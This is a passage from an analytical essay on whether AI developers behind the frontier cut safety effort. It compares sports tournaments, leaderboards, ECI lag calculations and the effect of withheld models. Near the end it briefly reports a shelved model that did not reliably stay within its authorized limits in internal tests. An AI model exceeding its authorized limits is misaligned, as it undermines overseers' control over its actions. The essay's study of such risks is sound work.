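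The biggest differences between neighbouring ranks were between first and second place and between third and fourth. Third place earns a medal and fourth does not, so lifters seem to respond to what they would gain by changing rank as well as to how far behind they are. AI developers may also have thresholds that matter more than a month of lag, such as being one of the two or three suppliers a large customer will consider.

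The weight lifters announced also depended on how close their nearest rivals were. Compared with lifters who had close rivals on both sides, those with a close rival only ahead announced 1.2 kg more, and those with a close rival only behind announced 1.2 kg less. Lifters therefore took more risk when they could catch someone and were more careful when the threat came from behind.

Genakos and Pagliero found, however, that lifters were less likely to lift a given weight when they were near the top of the ranking. Their chance of success was at least 10% higher in sixth place than in first, and the researchers think the leaders were choking under pressure. Someone who counted only failed lifts could easily conclude that leaders took bigger gambles. A researcher who counts AI developers' accidents without looking at the decisions that preceded them could make the same mistake.

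### Threatened leaders

Under a different hypothesis, the *threatened-leader hypothesis*, a developer that is ahead cuts its safety effort when a rival closes in, because the leader has the most to lose from a change of rank. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts this behavior when every team can see the others' capabilities. The weightlifting results count against the hypothesis, but a study of car racing gives it some support.

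Bothner, Kang and Stuart (2007), in *Competitive crowding and risk taking in a tournament*, used data for 1990 to 2003 from the top series of NASCAR, the American stock-car racing organization. They estimated the probability that a driver would crash in a race, given how many rivals were close in the standings. Drivers crashed more often when lower-ranked rivals were close enough to overtake them in the standings. Rivals just above them had a smaller effect.

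These results apply to any driver with rivals close behind, even one in twentieth place, so they aren't specifically about leaders. A crash is also a less direct measure of risk-taking than the weight a lifter announces, because the threatened drivers may have chosen to drive more dangerously or may have made more mistakes under pressure, as the leading weightlifters did.

If the drivers did choose to take more risk, the two sports may differ because a weightlifter who makes a safe lift adds to a score that nobody can take away, while a driver who slows down gets overtaken. AI development seems closer to car racing in this respect, since a developer that stops improving its models will lose its lead within months. But a leading developer can protect its position in ways that a driver can't, for example by signing customers to long contracts.

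Other studies of sport found no clear effect of position:

- O'Roark, Wood and Demblowski (2012), in *Tournament Chasing NASCAR Style*, looked at NASCAR's playoff season. Accidents increased once the playoffs began, but the increase had nothing to do with how far drivers were from the leaders of their groups.
- *Leading-effect, risk-taking and sabotage in two-stage tournaments* examined professional teams that met in two stages. Theory predicts that a team that is behind in the second stage will gamble because it has nothing to lose, but the data did not support this.
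- A study of Formula One racing from 1970 to 2014, which Pacific Standard's *A New Study on Racetrack Collisions Shows How Competition Escalates Into Conflict* describes, found that collisions were most likely between drivers of similar age and status. That points to rivalry between equals, with no special role for the one behind.

The threatened-leader hypothesis means that a researcher has to measure each developer's distance to its closest follower as well as its lag behind the frontier. A leader's lag is zero whether the runner-up is a week or a year behind, so lag alone cannot show whether a follower is close enough to threaten the leader. Without the distance measure, a finding that leaders and laggards make similar safety efforts could mean that position has no effect, or that both are cutting corners for different reasons.

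### Scientists who can't see their rivals

Competition can also lower quality when nobody knows who is ahead. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Several teams may work on the same protein, and the first to publish gets more of the credit. In *Scooped!*, Hill and Stein (2025) found that teams that lost such a race received 21% fewer citations. A public database records objective measures of each finished structure's quality, such as the finest detail the data can resolve.

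Hill and Stein used what was known about each protein beforehand to predict how many citations its structure would attract. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with structures at the 10th. The more promising structures were 60% more likely to be the subject of a race. Scientists finished these structures more than two months faster, but the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, a large difference.

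Promising proteins might simply be harder to work on, so the study looked at government-funded groups that map a wide variety of structures and care less about publishing first. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the quality of these groups' work should have fallen just as steeply as the proteins became more promising, but it fell less. In a separate survey experiment, Hill and Stein randomly varied how much competition scientists perceived. Those who believed a project was very competitive reported working faster and doing fewer quality checks.

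This study provides better causal evidence than the AI race experiment, but about competition in general. The teams can't observe each other's progress, so the study can't show whether trailing teams do worse work than leading ones. It supports the broad warnings about racing from Hassabis and Amodei more than the narrow claim that trailing developers take more safety risk. It also relies on a comparison group that does similar work with less pressure to be first, and no frontier AI developer fits that description well.

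In structural biology, other teams later redo the poor structures, which recovers most of the lost quality. The study estimates that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. Some AI failures, by contrast, may be impossible to repair. A developer can improve the safeguards on a model it runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one that thousands of people have already downloaded.

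### From players to companies

In a 2017 article for the World Economic Forum, Christos Genakos compared athletes with firms and suggested that a pharmaceutical company that is behind in a patent race may start exploring riskier projects. That is plausible for AI developers too, but a riskier project isn't necessarily more dangerous. A weightlifter can gamble only by adding weight to the bar, whereas a trailing developer could bet on an untested training method, or borrow heavily to buy chips, and still test its next model as thoroughly as the last. Even conclusive evidence that trailing competitors take more risks would therefore not show whether they take more safety risks.

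The contests also differ from AI development in who is harmed. A failed lift hurts the lifter's own result, and only the winner loses earnings after a setback in the AI race experiment, but much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on people outside the company. Developers that bear only part of the harm have less reason to be careful, whatever their position, so these contests may understate how much risk companies will take. They also provide little evidence on whether shared harm would make laggards react more strongly than leaders. Fernández Domingos and Han list the focus on private risk among the limitations of their study.

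Real developers have several rivals. Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015), in *No guts, no glory*, ran tournaments in which the best strategy was to take no risk. In the most competitive version, fewer than 10% of participants followed it in the first rounds. Participants took less risk when the researchers reduced the number of contestants or stopped showing everyone what the winners had chosen. Gürtler, Struth and Thon (2023), in *Competition and Risk-Taking*, found that more competitors and closer competition also led professional biathletes to take more risk. An experiment with only two players can't compare the strength of this effect with that of falling behind.

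All of these athletes and players could check the standings, while AI developers have to guess at their rivals' unreleased models. *Competitive Crowding and Risk Taking in a Tournament* found that the threat from lower-ranked drivers affected NASCAR drivers most when the rankings changed little from race to race. If companies behave in the same way, the effect may be weaker in an industry where the top model changes every few weeks. In the AI race experiment, the strongest predictor was the rival's last safety choice, which participants saw immediately. Companies often learn about a rival's testing only after a release, if at all.

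The largest extrapolation is from individuals to organizations. Participants in the AI race experiment were 28 years old on average and were paid a few pounds for about 20 minutes of tasks. In a company, researchers, safety staff, executives and investors all influence a release and may want different things. Hallila, Frankort and Aversa point out that employees compete for careers inside firms that are themselves competing, and that a threat from a lower-ranked firm differs from an opportunity to catch a higher-ranked one. An engineer whose promotion depends on shipping a model may want to hurry even when the company has a comfortable lead. Organizations also take time to change their plans. A weightlifter can announce a new weight within minutes of losing a place, but a developer that falls behind in March may already have fixed the testing schedule for its April model, so any cut in testing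 would appear only in the release after that.

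## Ranking developers by leaderboards and capability scores

Public rankings of AI models are the closest thing developers have to a scoreboard. Three kinds are in common use, and they can rank the same companies differently.

### Votes between pairs of models

The best-known leaderboard based on human votes is Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena and now simply as Arena. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, explain how the votes become scores. Counting wins would flatter a model that had faced weak opponents, so Arena fits a *Bradley-Terry model*, which chooses ratings so that the gap between two models predicts how often one will beat the other. On the usual scale, which comes from chess,

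> rating gap = 400 × log₁₀(votes won / votes lost)

Suppose model A wins 60 of 100 votes against model B, with no ties. The formula puts A about 70 points ahead. If B beats model C by the same margin, A is about 141 points ahead of C and should win 69% of votes against it, even if no visitor has compared the two.

With only 100 votes, however, A's true share could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%, so the gap could be anywhere from 3 to 144 points. With 3,000 votes and the same 60% share, the gap's range narrows to 58–83 points.

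### Composite indexes and ECI

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of test results. Version 5.0.1, described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general).

The choice of these weights can decide which developer leads. In September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied at 53 on version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index. Astra was 7.1 points ahead on a test of command-line work, which counted for 10% of the index, while Fable was ahead on long office projects. Doubling the weight of the command-line test, at the expense of tests on which the two were level, would have put Astra ahead by about 0.7 points.

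The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has no hand-set weights of this kind. Epoch AI infers the difficulty of each benchmark from the scores themselves, using an S-shaped curve:

> expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how steeply scores rise with capability. Epoch estimates these values together, choosing the set that best fits all the scores it has.

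Here is a made-up example with *a* = 1. One model scores 80% on an old benchmark and 50% on a new one, so the new one must be about 1.4 units harder. A second model was tested only on the new benchmark and scored 80%, so it must be about 1.4 units more capable than the first, and we can expect it to score 94% on the old benchmark. Chains of overlapping results let Epoch compare models released years apart.

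Epoch then rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. It scores a model only if the model has results on at least four benchmarks. Because Epoch estimates all the scores together, new data can change an old model's score, so a researcher who downloads the index again later may find that a developer's past position has changed.

### What a rank leaves out

The table shows the best model from each of the five American frontier developers in Epoch AI's data up to December 2025.

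| Rank | Developer | Best model | ECI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 151.5–158.4 |
| 2 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 149.0–157.0 |
| 3 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 | 146.6–152.6 |
| 4 | xAI | Grok 4 | 147.4 | 144.6–150.0 |
| 5 | Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 132.7 | 122.8–134.7 |

The gap between fourth and fifth place is 14.7 points, more than twice the gap between first and fourth. Ranks don't show the size of these gaps, which seriously weakens a test of the claim, because in several of the formal models a developer close behind the leader behaves differently from one far behind.

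Ranking also imposes an order on developers that are nearly tied. The intervals of the top three models overlap, so the true order could easily be different. Version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis index reversed part of the order. According to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*, GPT-5.2 scored 50, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 49 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 48. Google was first of the three on one index and last on the other. A study that relied on rank would have classed Google as the leader or as a laggard depending on which index it used, although it would probably have been more accurate to call the three tied.

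Ranking developers still has some merit. The essay *General capability* points out that measuring the speed of progress requires a scale on which equal distances mean equal amounts of capability, and that a score may get the order broadly right while distorting the distances. If that is true of ECI, Meta's 14.7 points are less informative than they look. Epoch designed the scale so that a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it, but warns that other things people care about need not rise in step with the score. Converting gaps into months is one way to avoid this problem, but it has its own difficulties.

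### How long a lead lasts

OpenAI's GPT-4 led ECI for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). After Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the lead changed 17 times by the middle of 2026, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks, according to Epoch's count as reported in The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

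These figures count models, though, so they can include cases where a company's new model passed its own earlier one. In the data behind the table above, the release dates and scores show that seven models led between September 2024 and November 2025, and six of them came from OpenAI. The exception was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led for a week. OpenAI therefore led almost without a break for 14 months, although a count of leading models would suggest frequent changes of leader. Some of the margins were also too small to mean much. GPT-5 Pro, for example, passed GPT-5 by 0.3 points.

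The lead has since passed between companies by narrow margins. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored one point higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro on ECI. ProPakistani reported that this was Anthropic's first lead on the index in about two years. That November, according to TecAdmin's dates, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days.

A company may hold a position for only a few weeks. It can respond in that time by bringing a release forward or cutting short the last round of outside testing, but seven weeks is too short to do much about the size of its safety team or the security of its data centers. If brief changes of rank affect safety effort at all, the effect should appear first in release dates and testing time.

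A developer's rank on a single day is a poor guide to the pressure it feels, because companies also act on what they expect to happen next. For most purposes, a better measure would be the share of roughly the previous six months that the developer spent in the lead, or its average gap over that time. If two companies are both in second place today, but one led for five of the past six months and the other has trailed for years, they are unlikely to feel the same pressure.

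### Private tests on Arena

Developers know people watch these rankings, and they try to do well on them. Singh and colleagues analyzed 2 million Arena votes and other records covering 243 models. They found that Arena let some companies test several unreleased versions of a model privately and publish the score of only one. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4. Google had 10 in the first three months of that year.

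Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result, because the top score partly reflects luck. Singh and colleagues showed this by submitting two identical copies of one model to the leaderboard. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. In their simulation, picking the best of 20 versions added about 50 points, though a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for 10 versions. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

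Arena replied that the simulation's result depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary. It estimated the real gain at around 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said this would shrink to nothing as new votes arrived. It pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, and said that its policy, published in March 2024, let any company test as many versions as Arena had room for.

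Most of the disagreement about size comes from that assumption. If scores follow a bell curve, gaining 50 points by picking the best of 20 versions requires a standard deviation of about 27 points between versions. Arena's gain of 11 points from 50 versions requires only about 5, which is close to what chance alone produces with 3,000 votes. The larger gain is therefore plausible if the versions really differ, but not if they are nearly identical, as Arena's figure implies.

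But if the versions differ, part of the gain is real, because the company has found one that voters prefer. The result would be fair if the company then released that version, but Singh and colleagues note that nothing guarantees it will. Critics accused Meta of publishing Llama 4 results from an internal version that the public did not get.

In its reply, Arena said it would mark retired models and state that every company may test several versions. If a company had tested more than 10 models in parallel, Arena would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in after the release. Artificial Analysis took a different precaution in September 2026, when it increased the weight of tests with private questions or answers from 40% to 45% of its index.

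Trailing companies may have the most to gain from inflating their scores, which is a problem for testing the claim about laggards. Meta, the heaviest user of private testing in these data, was also far behind on ECI at the time. That is only one case, but Epoch also reports some evidence that developers of *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, optimize for benchmarks more aggressively. Most of the open-weight models near the top come from trailing companies, so public scores could understate how far behind the developers under the most pressure are. A study would then record them as cutting safety testing while only slightly behind.

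### New versions and different software

Revising an index also changes its scores. The top score on the Artificial Analysis index fell from 73 to 50 when version 4.0 replaced the previous one, although no model had become less capable. Researchers can avoid misreading such a drop by comparing scores only within the same version, but a new version can also change the ranking.

For example, TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported that when GPT-6 Astra came out in early September 2026, it scored 61 on the version of Artificial Analysis's index then in use. That was five points behind Claude Fable 5.1 and also behind Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Within a week, Artificial Analysis had updated the index twice, and on version 4.3 Astra tied with Fable for first place, five points ahead of Muse Spark. The changes included removing a banking support test on which Astra had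 done worse than its predecessor and adding an office automation test on which it came first. Artificial Analysis had planned these changes as part of a larger revision, partly to replace tests that had become too easy. But a dataset that mixed the versions would wrongly record OpenAI as catching up with Anthropic that week.

The software around a model affects its score even more. A *harness* is the program that connects a model to a test and controls which tools the model can use and what it remembers between steps. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports same-day results for two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. Astra's best score with it was 62.7%. Astra reached 99.9% with a second harness, which used OpenAI's own features to preserve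 the model's hidden reasoning and condense long histories. It still scored 96.7% with the second harness when its reasoning effort was set to none.

The fair comparison with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was 62.7% to 7.8%, because Sol had used the standard harness. Many people compared Sol's 7.8% with the 99.9% instead. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown that turning on the same two features raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

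A change of harness can also erase a gap between rivals. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness but cleared every level with one that Nvidia built. Astra was therefore far ahead of Opus 5 on the standard harness and about level with it when each had better software. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result. The standard harness is the right one for comparing models, but a company worried about losing customers would want to know what a rival's complete product can do.

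### Does ECI underrate Claude?

Even a perfectly run index compresses many abilities into one number. One criticism of ECI is that it underrates Anthropic as a result, because Claude models have strengths that a single number doesn't capture. The evidence comes from Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which looked for patterns in the benchmark scores behind the index. The strongest pattern, a general tendency to do well on everything, accounted for about half the variation. In a second, much weaker pattern, some models were good at multi-step computer tasks but worse at vision and advanced mathematics, while others had the opposite strengths. The five models that best fit the first of these profiles were all Claude models.

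Because ECI leaves out the second pattern, it underrates Claude for someone who wants a coding assistant and overrates it for someone who wants help with mathematics. Epoch called the pattern "borderline significant", and the models it analyzed date from 2025 or earlier. Claude Fable 5 still took the lead on the index in 2026.

The criticism applies more strongly to measuring race position. Epoch says Anthropic has focused on coding agents, and a company that sells mainly to programmers could be third on ECI and reasonably believe it is winning. Epoch also calculates separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, so a researcher could measure each developer's position in the market it cares about most.

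### When rank is the right measure

Rank is the right variable for AI developers if managers, customers or investors care more about a developer's rank than about how far it trails its competitors, as in weightlifting, where medals depend on rank.

There is some evidence that people judge AI developers by leaderboards and capability scores. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by Arena scores. PYMNTS notes that both Anthropic and Google cite the Artificial Analysis index. Customers don't always follow the rankings, though. In *AI #197*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model in late 2026 but still mostly used the older Claude Opus 5.5, because he found Astra less useful in practice.

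Managers may be watching scores that outsiders never see. According to online notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic runs its own version of ECI with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

A researcher who uses rank because people react to it should use an archived copy of the ranking from that day, including any inflated scores and bad comparisons. Investors in September 2026 could react only to the figures they had seen. A later, corrected estimate better measures which company was really ahead, and the two can differ on who was trailing when a developer decided how long to test its model. The researcher also needs some reason to think that the people making that decision cared about that ranking. Launch announcements and investor pitches are sensible places to look, since a company that advertises its place on a leaderboard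 probably notices when it loses it.

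## Months behind the frontier

A lag in months is easier to interpret than a gap in index points and to compare with the weeks a developer spends on testing. But estimates of the lag can vary by several months depending on the calculation method.

### Two ways to count

At the end of August 2026, Google's best model on ECI was Gemini 3.7 Flash, with a score of 157.1. The *look-up method* measures Google's lag as the time since the frontier passed that score. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro passed it on 5 March, which puts Google 5.9 months behind.

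The *division method* starts from the score gap instead:

> lag in months = 12 × score gap / points the frontier gains in a year

The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, was 5.4 points ahead of Google's. Epoch finds that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, so this gap equals a lag of 4.6 months. That is shorter than the look-up figure partly because no developer had raised the frontier since 9 June. When no new models are released, the look-up lag keeps growing while the score gap stays the same.

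The look-up method uses only the order of the scores, so it still works if a point means more in one part of the scale than in another. Its weakness is that the frontier moves in jumps, so a company's measured lag doesn't change steadily with its score. At the end of August, Meta's best model scored 155.16 and xAI's scored 156.15, yet both companies were 6.8 months behind, because the frontier had jumped from 155.07 to 156.22 in one day. If Meta had scored 0.1 points lower, its lag would have been 8.6 months.

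Dividing the score gap by the rate of progress gives smoother results but assumes that the rate is steady. Epoch AI has estimated the rate at 15 points a year after April 2024 and 8 points before. A 5-point gap equals a lag of four months at the faster rate and seven and a half at the slower one. Division also increases every trailing developer's lag whenever the leader's score rises. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 when it came out in early September, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Its release added roughly three months to Google's lag by division but did not change the look-up lag, because the date the frontier passed Google's score was still 5 March.

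When a developer has lost the lead, it makes more sense to count its lag from the date it was overtaken. OpenAI's best score in August was still the 161.7 it had set in April, so counting from April would put OpenAI four months behind its own model. Fable 5 overtook OpenAI on 9 June, which gives a lag of 2.7 months. The division method gives only 0.7 months, because Fable 5 was less than a point ahead.

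### Four months, six months or eight and a half

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points, which Epoch compared to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An 8-point gap seems inconsistent with a four-month lag, because 8 points should take 6.4 months at 15 points a year, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 eight and a half months after GPT-5.

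Most of the difference between 4 and 6.4 months comes from Epoch's generous definition of catching up. Epoch recalculates the index many times, each time with a random resample of the benchmark results (*bootstrapping*). It counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed model if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. When Epoch required the open model's main estimate to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

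Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the best open model when the study period ended on 28 May 2026. It scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the first model to pass that score, on 18 November 2025, so by the strict rule Kimi's lag was 6.3 months. But Kimi's confidence interval ran from 148.4 to 159.3, so it might have been as good as Gemini 3 Pro, or even GPT-5.2 Pro, which took the lead in December. If it counts as level with both, the lag is measured from the release of GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February 2026 and is 3.7 months.

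Under the generous rule, the less precisely Epoch can score a model, the more easily the model counts as having caught up. The strict rule is better for testing the claim about laggards, since a developer shouldn't look closer to the frontier just because it has few published results.

The frontier took eight and a half months to gain 8 points after GPT-5, partly because it improved more slowly than 15 points a year and partly because one model happened to fall just short. GPT-5.4 Pro came out less than seven months after GPT-5 and scored 7.7 points above it at the time. In the September version of the index, it scored 8.6 points above GPT-5, which shortens the time the frontier took to gain 8 points to 6.9 months.

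### What a group's lag leaves out

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open models were three months behind on average, with a gap of about 7 points. It also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The Chinese estimate treats two models as equal if they are within one point of each other, instead of using the 5% rule. This difference may help explain why the Chinese lag was longer, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open.

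The lag can also depend on the task. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open model it had tested, was four to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber capability. The model performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on narrow tasks, but only as well as Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on longer ones. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for earlier open models.

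These lags are all for groups, and a group's lag is that of its best member, so a single developer's lag has to be calculated from the underlying scores. On 23 April 2026, the best Chinese model, Kimi K2.6, was 5.1 months behind by the strict look-up method. DeepSeek, which had not improved on its best score since December, was 12.2 months behind. A study that gave DeepSeek the average Chinese lag would miss most of the pressure it was under on that date, the day before it released its next model.

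### Lags for single developers

An informal calculation posted on an internet forum in early 2026 estimated how many months eight developers were behind the frontier. It compared each developer's best ECI score with a straight trend line that rose by 15 points a year. A developer could therefore be ahead of the line and have a negative lag, and even the leader could be behind it.

The results are useful but need some corrections. The post gives 137.5 as the frontier's score in February 2025. But GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and at 15 points a year the frontier would have been at 137.5 ten months earlier, in October 2024. This mistake doesn't seem to have affected the table, since Epoch's older scores reproduce several of its entries to within a few tenths of a month.

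Two of the entries have problems with dates. Google appears to have been 0.6 months ahead of the trend in May 2024 because the older data attached the score of Gemini 1.5 Pro's September version to its May version. With the right score, Google was about three months behind. The calculation also has xAI falling 11.5 months behind just before April 2025, when Grok 3 became available to outside programmers. But xAI had launched Grok 3 on 17 February, and using that date reduces the lag to 10 months.

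The table below shows the informal results for six of the developers alongside an update. The update applies the strict look-up method to Epoch's September 2026 data, covers January 2025 to August 2026, and uses the February date for Grok 3. All figures are in months.

| Developer | Informal calculation, smallest to largest | Updated smallest | Updated largest | Updated average | On 31 August 2026 |
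|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −1.6 to 5.7 | 0 | 2.7 (August 2026) | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Anthropic | 1.2 to 7.1 | 0 | 7.3 (November 2025) | 3.5 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | −0.6 to 7.2 | 0 | 8.0 (August 2026) | 3.8 | 5.9 |
| xAI | 1.0 to 11.5 | 2.0 (February 2025) | 10.1 (February 2026) | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek | 1.8 to 11.9 | 1.1 (January 2025) | 12.2 (April 2026) | 7.3 | 6.8 |
| Meta | 5.0 to 19.5 | 4.6 (April 2026) | 18.8 (April 2026) | 10.5 | 6.8 |

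The averages separate the developers much better than the extremes do. DeepSeek once came within about a month of the frontier, closer than xAI ever did, but was further behind on average. The last column is misleading on its own, because it shows xAI, DeepSeek and Meta level after 20 months in which their average lags were very different.

Meta's smallest and largest lags both occurred in April 2026. On 7 April its best model was still Llama 4 Maverick, released a year earlier, and the company was 18.8 months behind the frontier. The next day it released Muse Spark, and its lag fell to 4.6 months.

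### The sawtooth and Grok 4

All laggards follow this pattern to some degree. Between improvements, a laggard's look-up lag grows by one month every month, whatever its rivals do. When it releases a better model, the lag can drop within a day. On a graph, the line looks like the teeth of a saw. Here is xAI's, for each release that raised its best score by enough to shorten its lag:

| Release | Lag the day before | Lag on the day |
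|---|---|---|
| Grok 3, February 2025 | 5.2 months | 2.0 months |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 6.7 months | 2.8 months |
| Grok 4.20, February 2026 | 10.1 months | 3.0 months |
| Grok 4.5, July 2026 | 7.6 months | 6.9 months |
| Grok 4.6, August 2026 | 8.0 months | 6.2 months |

A developer's smallest lags therefore come on release days, which is also when outsiders can see its safety decisions. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests of a model. In the informal calculation, xAI's lag was smallest that month, at 1.0 month. A researcher who matched the missing card to that figure would count it as evidence against the claim that trailing developers take more safety risk, but using the lag from the day before, almost seven months, would make it evidence for the claim.

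The earlier date is better in principle, because the lag must come before the decision it is supposed to explain. But xAI's managers already had Grok 4 and probably knew roughly how well it would score, so on 8 July they may have felt nearly level with OpenAI, whatever the public data showed.

Measuring the lag just before a release also introduces reverse causation, because a developer that spends an extra month testing a model adds a month to its own lag. The best time to measure the lag is when the developer decides how long to test, but outsiders rarely know that date. A fixed point before the release, such as three months, is a reasonable substitute. For Grok 4, that would be 9 April 2025, when xAI was 3.7 months behind.

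No single date is clearly right, so a study should repeat its analysis with several. If the result depends on whether xAI counts as 2.8, 3.7 or 6.7 months behind, the data can't support a conclusion about Grok 4.

### Error in months

ECI scores have confidence intervals that can span several months when converted into time. In the data up to December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro's interval ran from 151.5 to 158.4. Its width, 6.8 points before the endpoints were rounded, equals about 5.5 months at 15 points a year. By September 2026, Epoch had narrowed the interval to 3.8 points, or 3.2 months at the newer rate of 14 points a year. A researcher who can wait for more test results will get a more precise estimate of the lag.

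Even so, the scores can't reliably rank the trailing American developers. If we treat the frontier's own scores as exact and convert both ends of each developer's score interval into a lag, Google was 4.3 to 6.8 months behind on 31 August 2026, while xAI and Meta were each 5.9 to 8.6 months behind. Google was probably the closest of the three, but the data are also compatible with a tie.

Small errors in a score affect the lag most when the score is close to an earlier record. Grok 4 scored 146.9, 0.15 points below OpenAI's o3. If it had scored a fifth of a point higher, its lag on release day would have been one month instead of 2.8. Managers would not plausibly behave differently over a fifth of a point. A study should therefore calculate the lag for every bootstrap version of the index and use all the resulting lags in its analysis.

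Errors in different models' scores are related. A misleadingly easy benchmark, for example, may raise the scores of both the leading and trailing models and leave the gap between them almost unchanged. Epoch's study of open models allowed for this by comparing both models within the same recalculation.

Given these errors, a slip from one month behind the frontier to five might be detectable, but a slip from one month to two would not be, at least for a single release.

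### Public and private tests

Repeating the calculation can't fix errors that all point the same way. Developers can train on public benchmarks, or on tasks much like them, while the questions in private benchmarks are hidden. An informal analysis from 2026 compared open and closed models on nine public benchmarks and eight private ones. It set a series of score thresholds on each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing each threshold and the first open model doing so. For example, DeepSeek's R1 crossed several thresholds in January 2025 that OpenAI's o1-preview had crossed 4.3 months earlier.

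On public benchmarks, open models were roughly four to six months behind. On private ones, they were eight to ten months behind.

Some of this difference may come from how people run the private tests. Several testers use outside hosting companies for open models to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. The analysis also relied on an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, for many judgments about which comparisons to accept, although the researchers overruled some of them. Still, the result fits Epoch's view that developers of open models work harder to raise their public scores.

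If so, ECI may understate the lags of open developers by several months. The correction may be smaller for a trailing developer with closed models, such as xAI. Meta is a particularly difficult case because it moved from open models to a closed one when it replaced Llama 4 with Muse Spark. If public tests overstated Llama 4's abilities more than Muse Spark's, Meta's real lag fell by more than 14 months that day.

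### Models that developers hold back

The most serious bias comes from models that ECI cannot score. It covers only models with enough public test results, and Epoch notes that leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. A developer that holds back a model because it is dangerous therefore looks further behind than it is.

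Anthropic did not put Claude Mythos Preview on general release in the spring of 2026, and Epoch's data contain no score for it. Anthropic's released models were between 2.3 and 4.1 months behind the frontier during April. But AISI reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had shown some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began. If Mythos Preview was as capable overall as Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, Anthropic was ahead of every released model in April. The cyber results don't prove that, but they make a lag of several months hard to believe.

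OpenAI made a similar decision later that year. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Until OpenAI's next release, the public data could cover only its older models, and any rival that passed them would seem to have overtaken the company.

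Cases like these bias a test against the claim, because they make cautious developers look like laggards and so make laggards as a group seem more careful. A study of releases also leaves out the decision to withhold a model, which is arguably the developer's strongest safety effort of the year. The developer's next release may then appear with an inflated lag and an ordinary amount of testing.

If the leader is withholding a better model, other developers are also further behind than the released models suggest. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reported in August that the leading labs had more capable models they had not yet released, some because they were too sensitive. A Meta employee told the outlet that the company still felt behind, even though Meta had cut its measured lag by about a year since early April.

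The gap between a model's announcement and its release can affect a rival's measured lag as much as a formal decision to withhold the model, and not every such delay is a safety decision. Epoch's records give 20 December 2024 as o3's publication date and 16 April 2025 as its release date. When Grok 4 came out, it was 2.8 months behind o3 counting from the April release and 6.6 months behind counting from December, although the model OpenAI announced may not have been identical to the one it released.

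A partial remedy is to calculate two lags for each developer, one from released models only and one that also includes unreleased models whose existence and approximate capability outsiders can confirm. Testers with early access, such as AISI, could provide that confirmation. The researcher should also record each decision to withhold a model as a separate safety decision, with its own date and lag, and note the developer's stated reason, since a company that withholds a model because it costs too much to run has not necessarily made any safety effort.

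## Compute share and talent flows as measures of position

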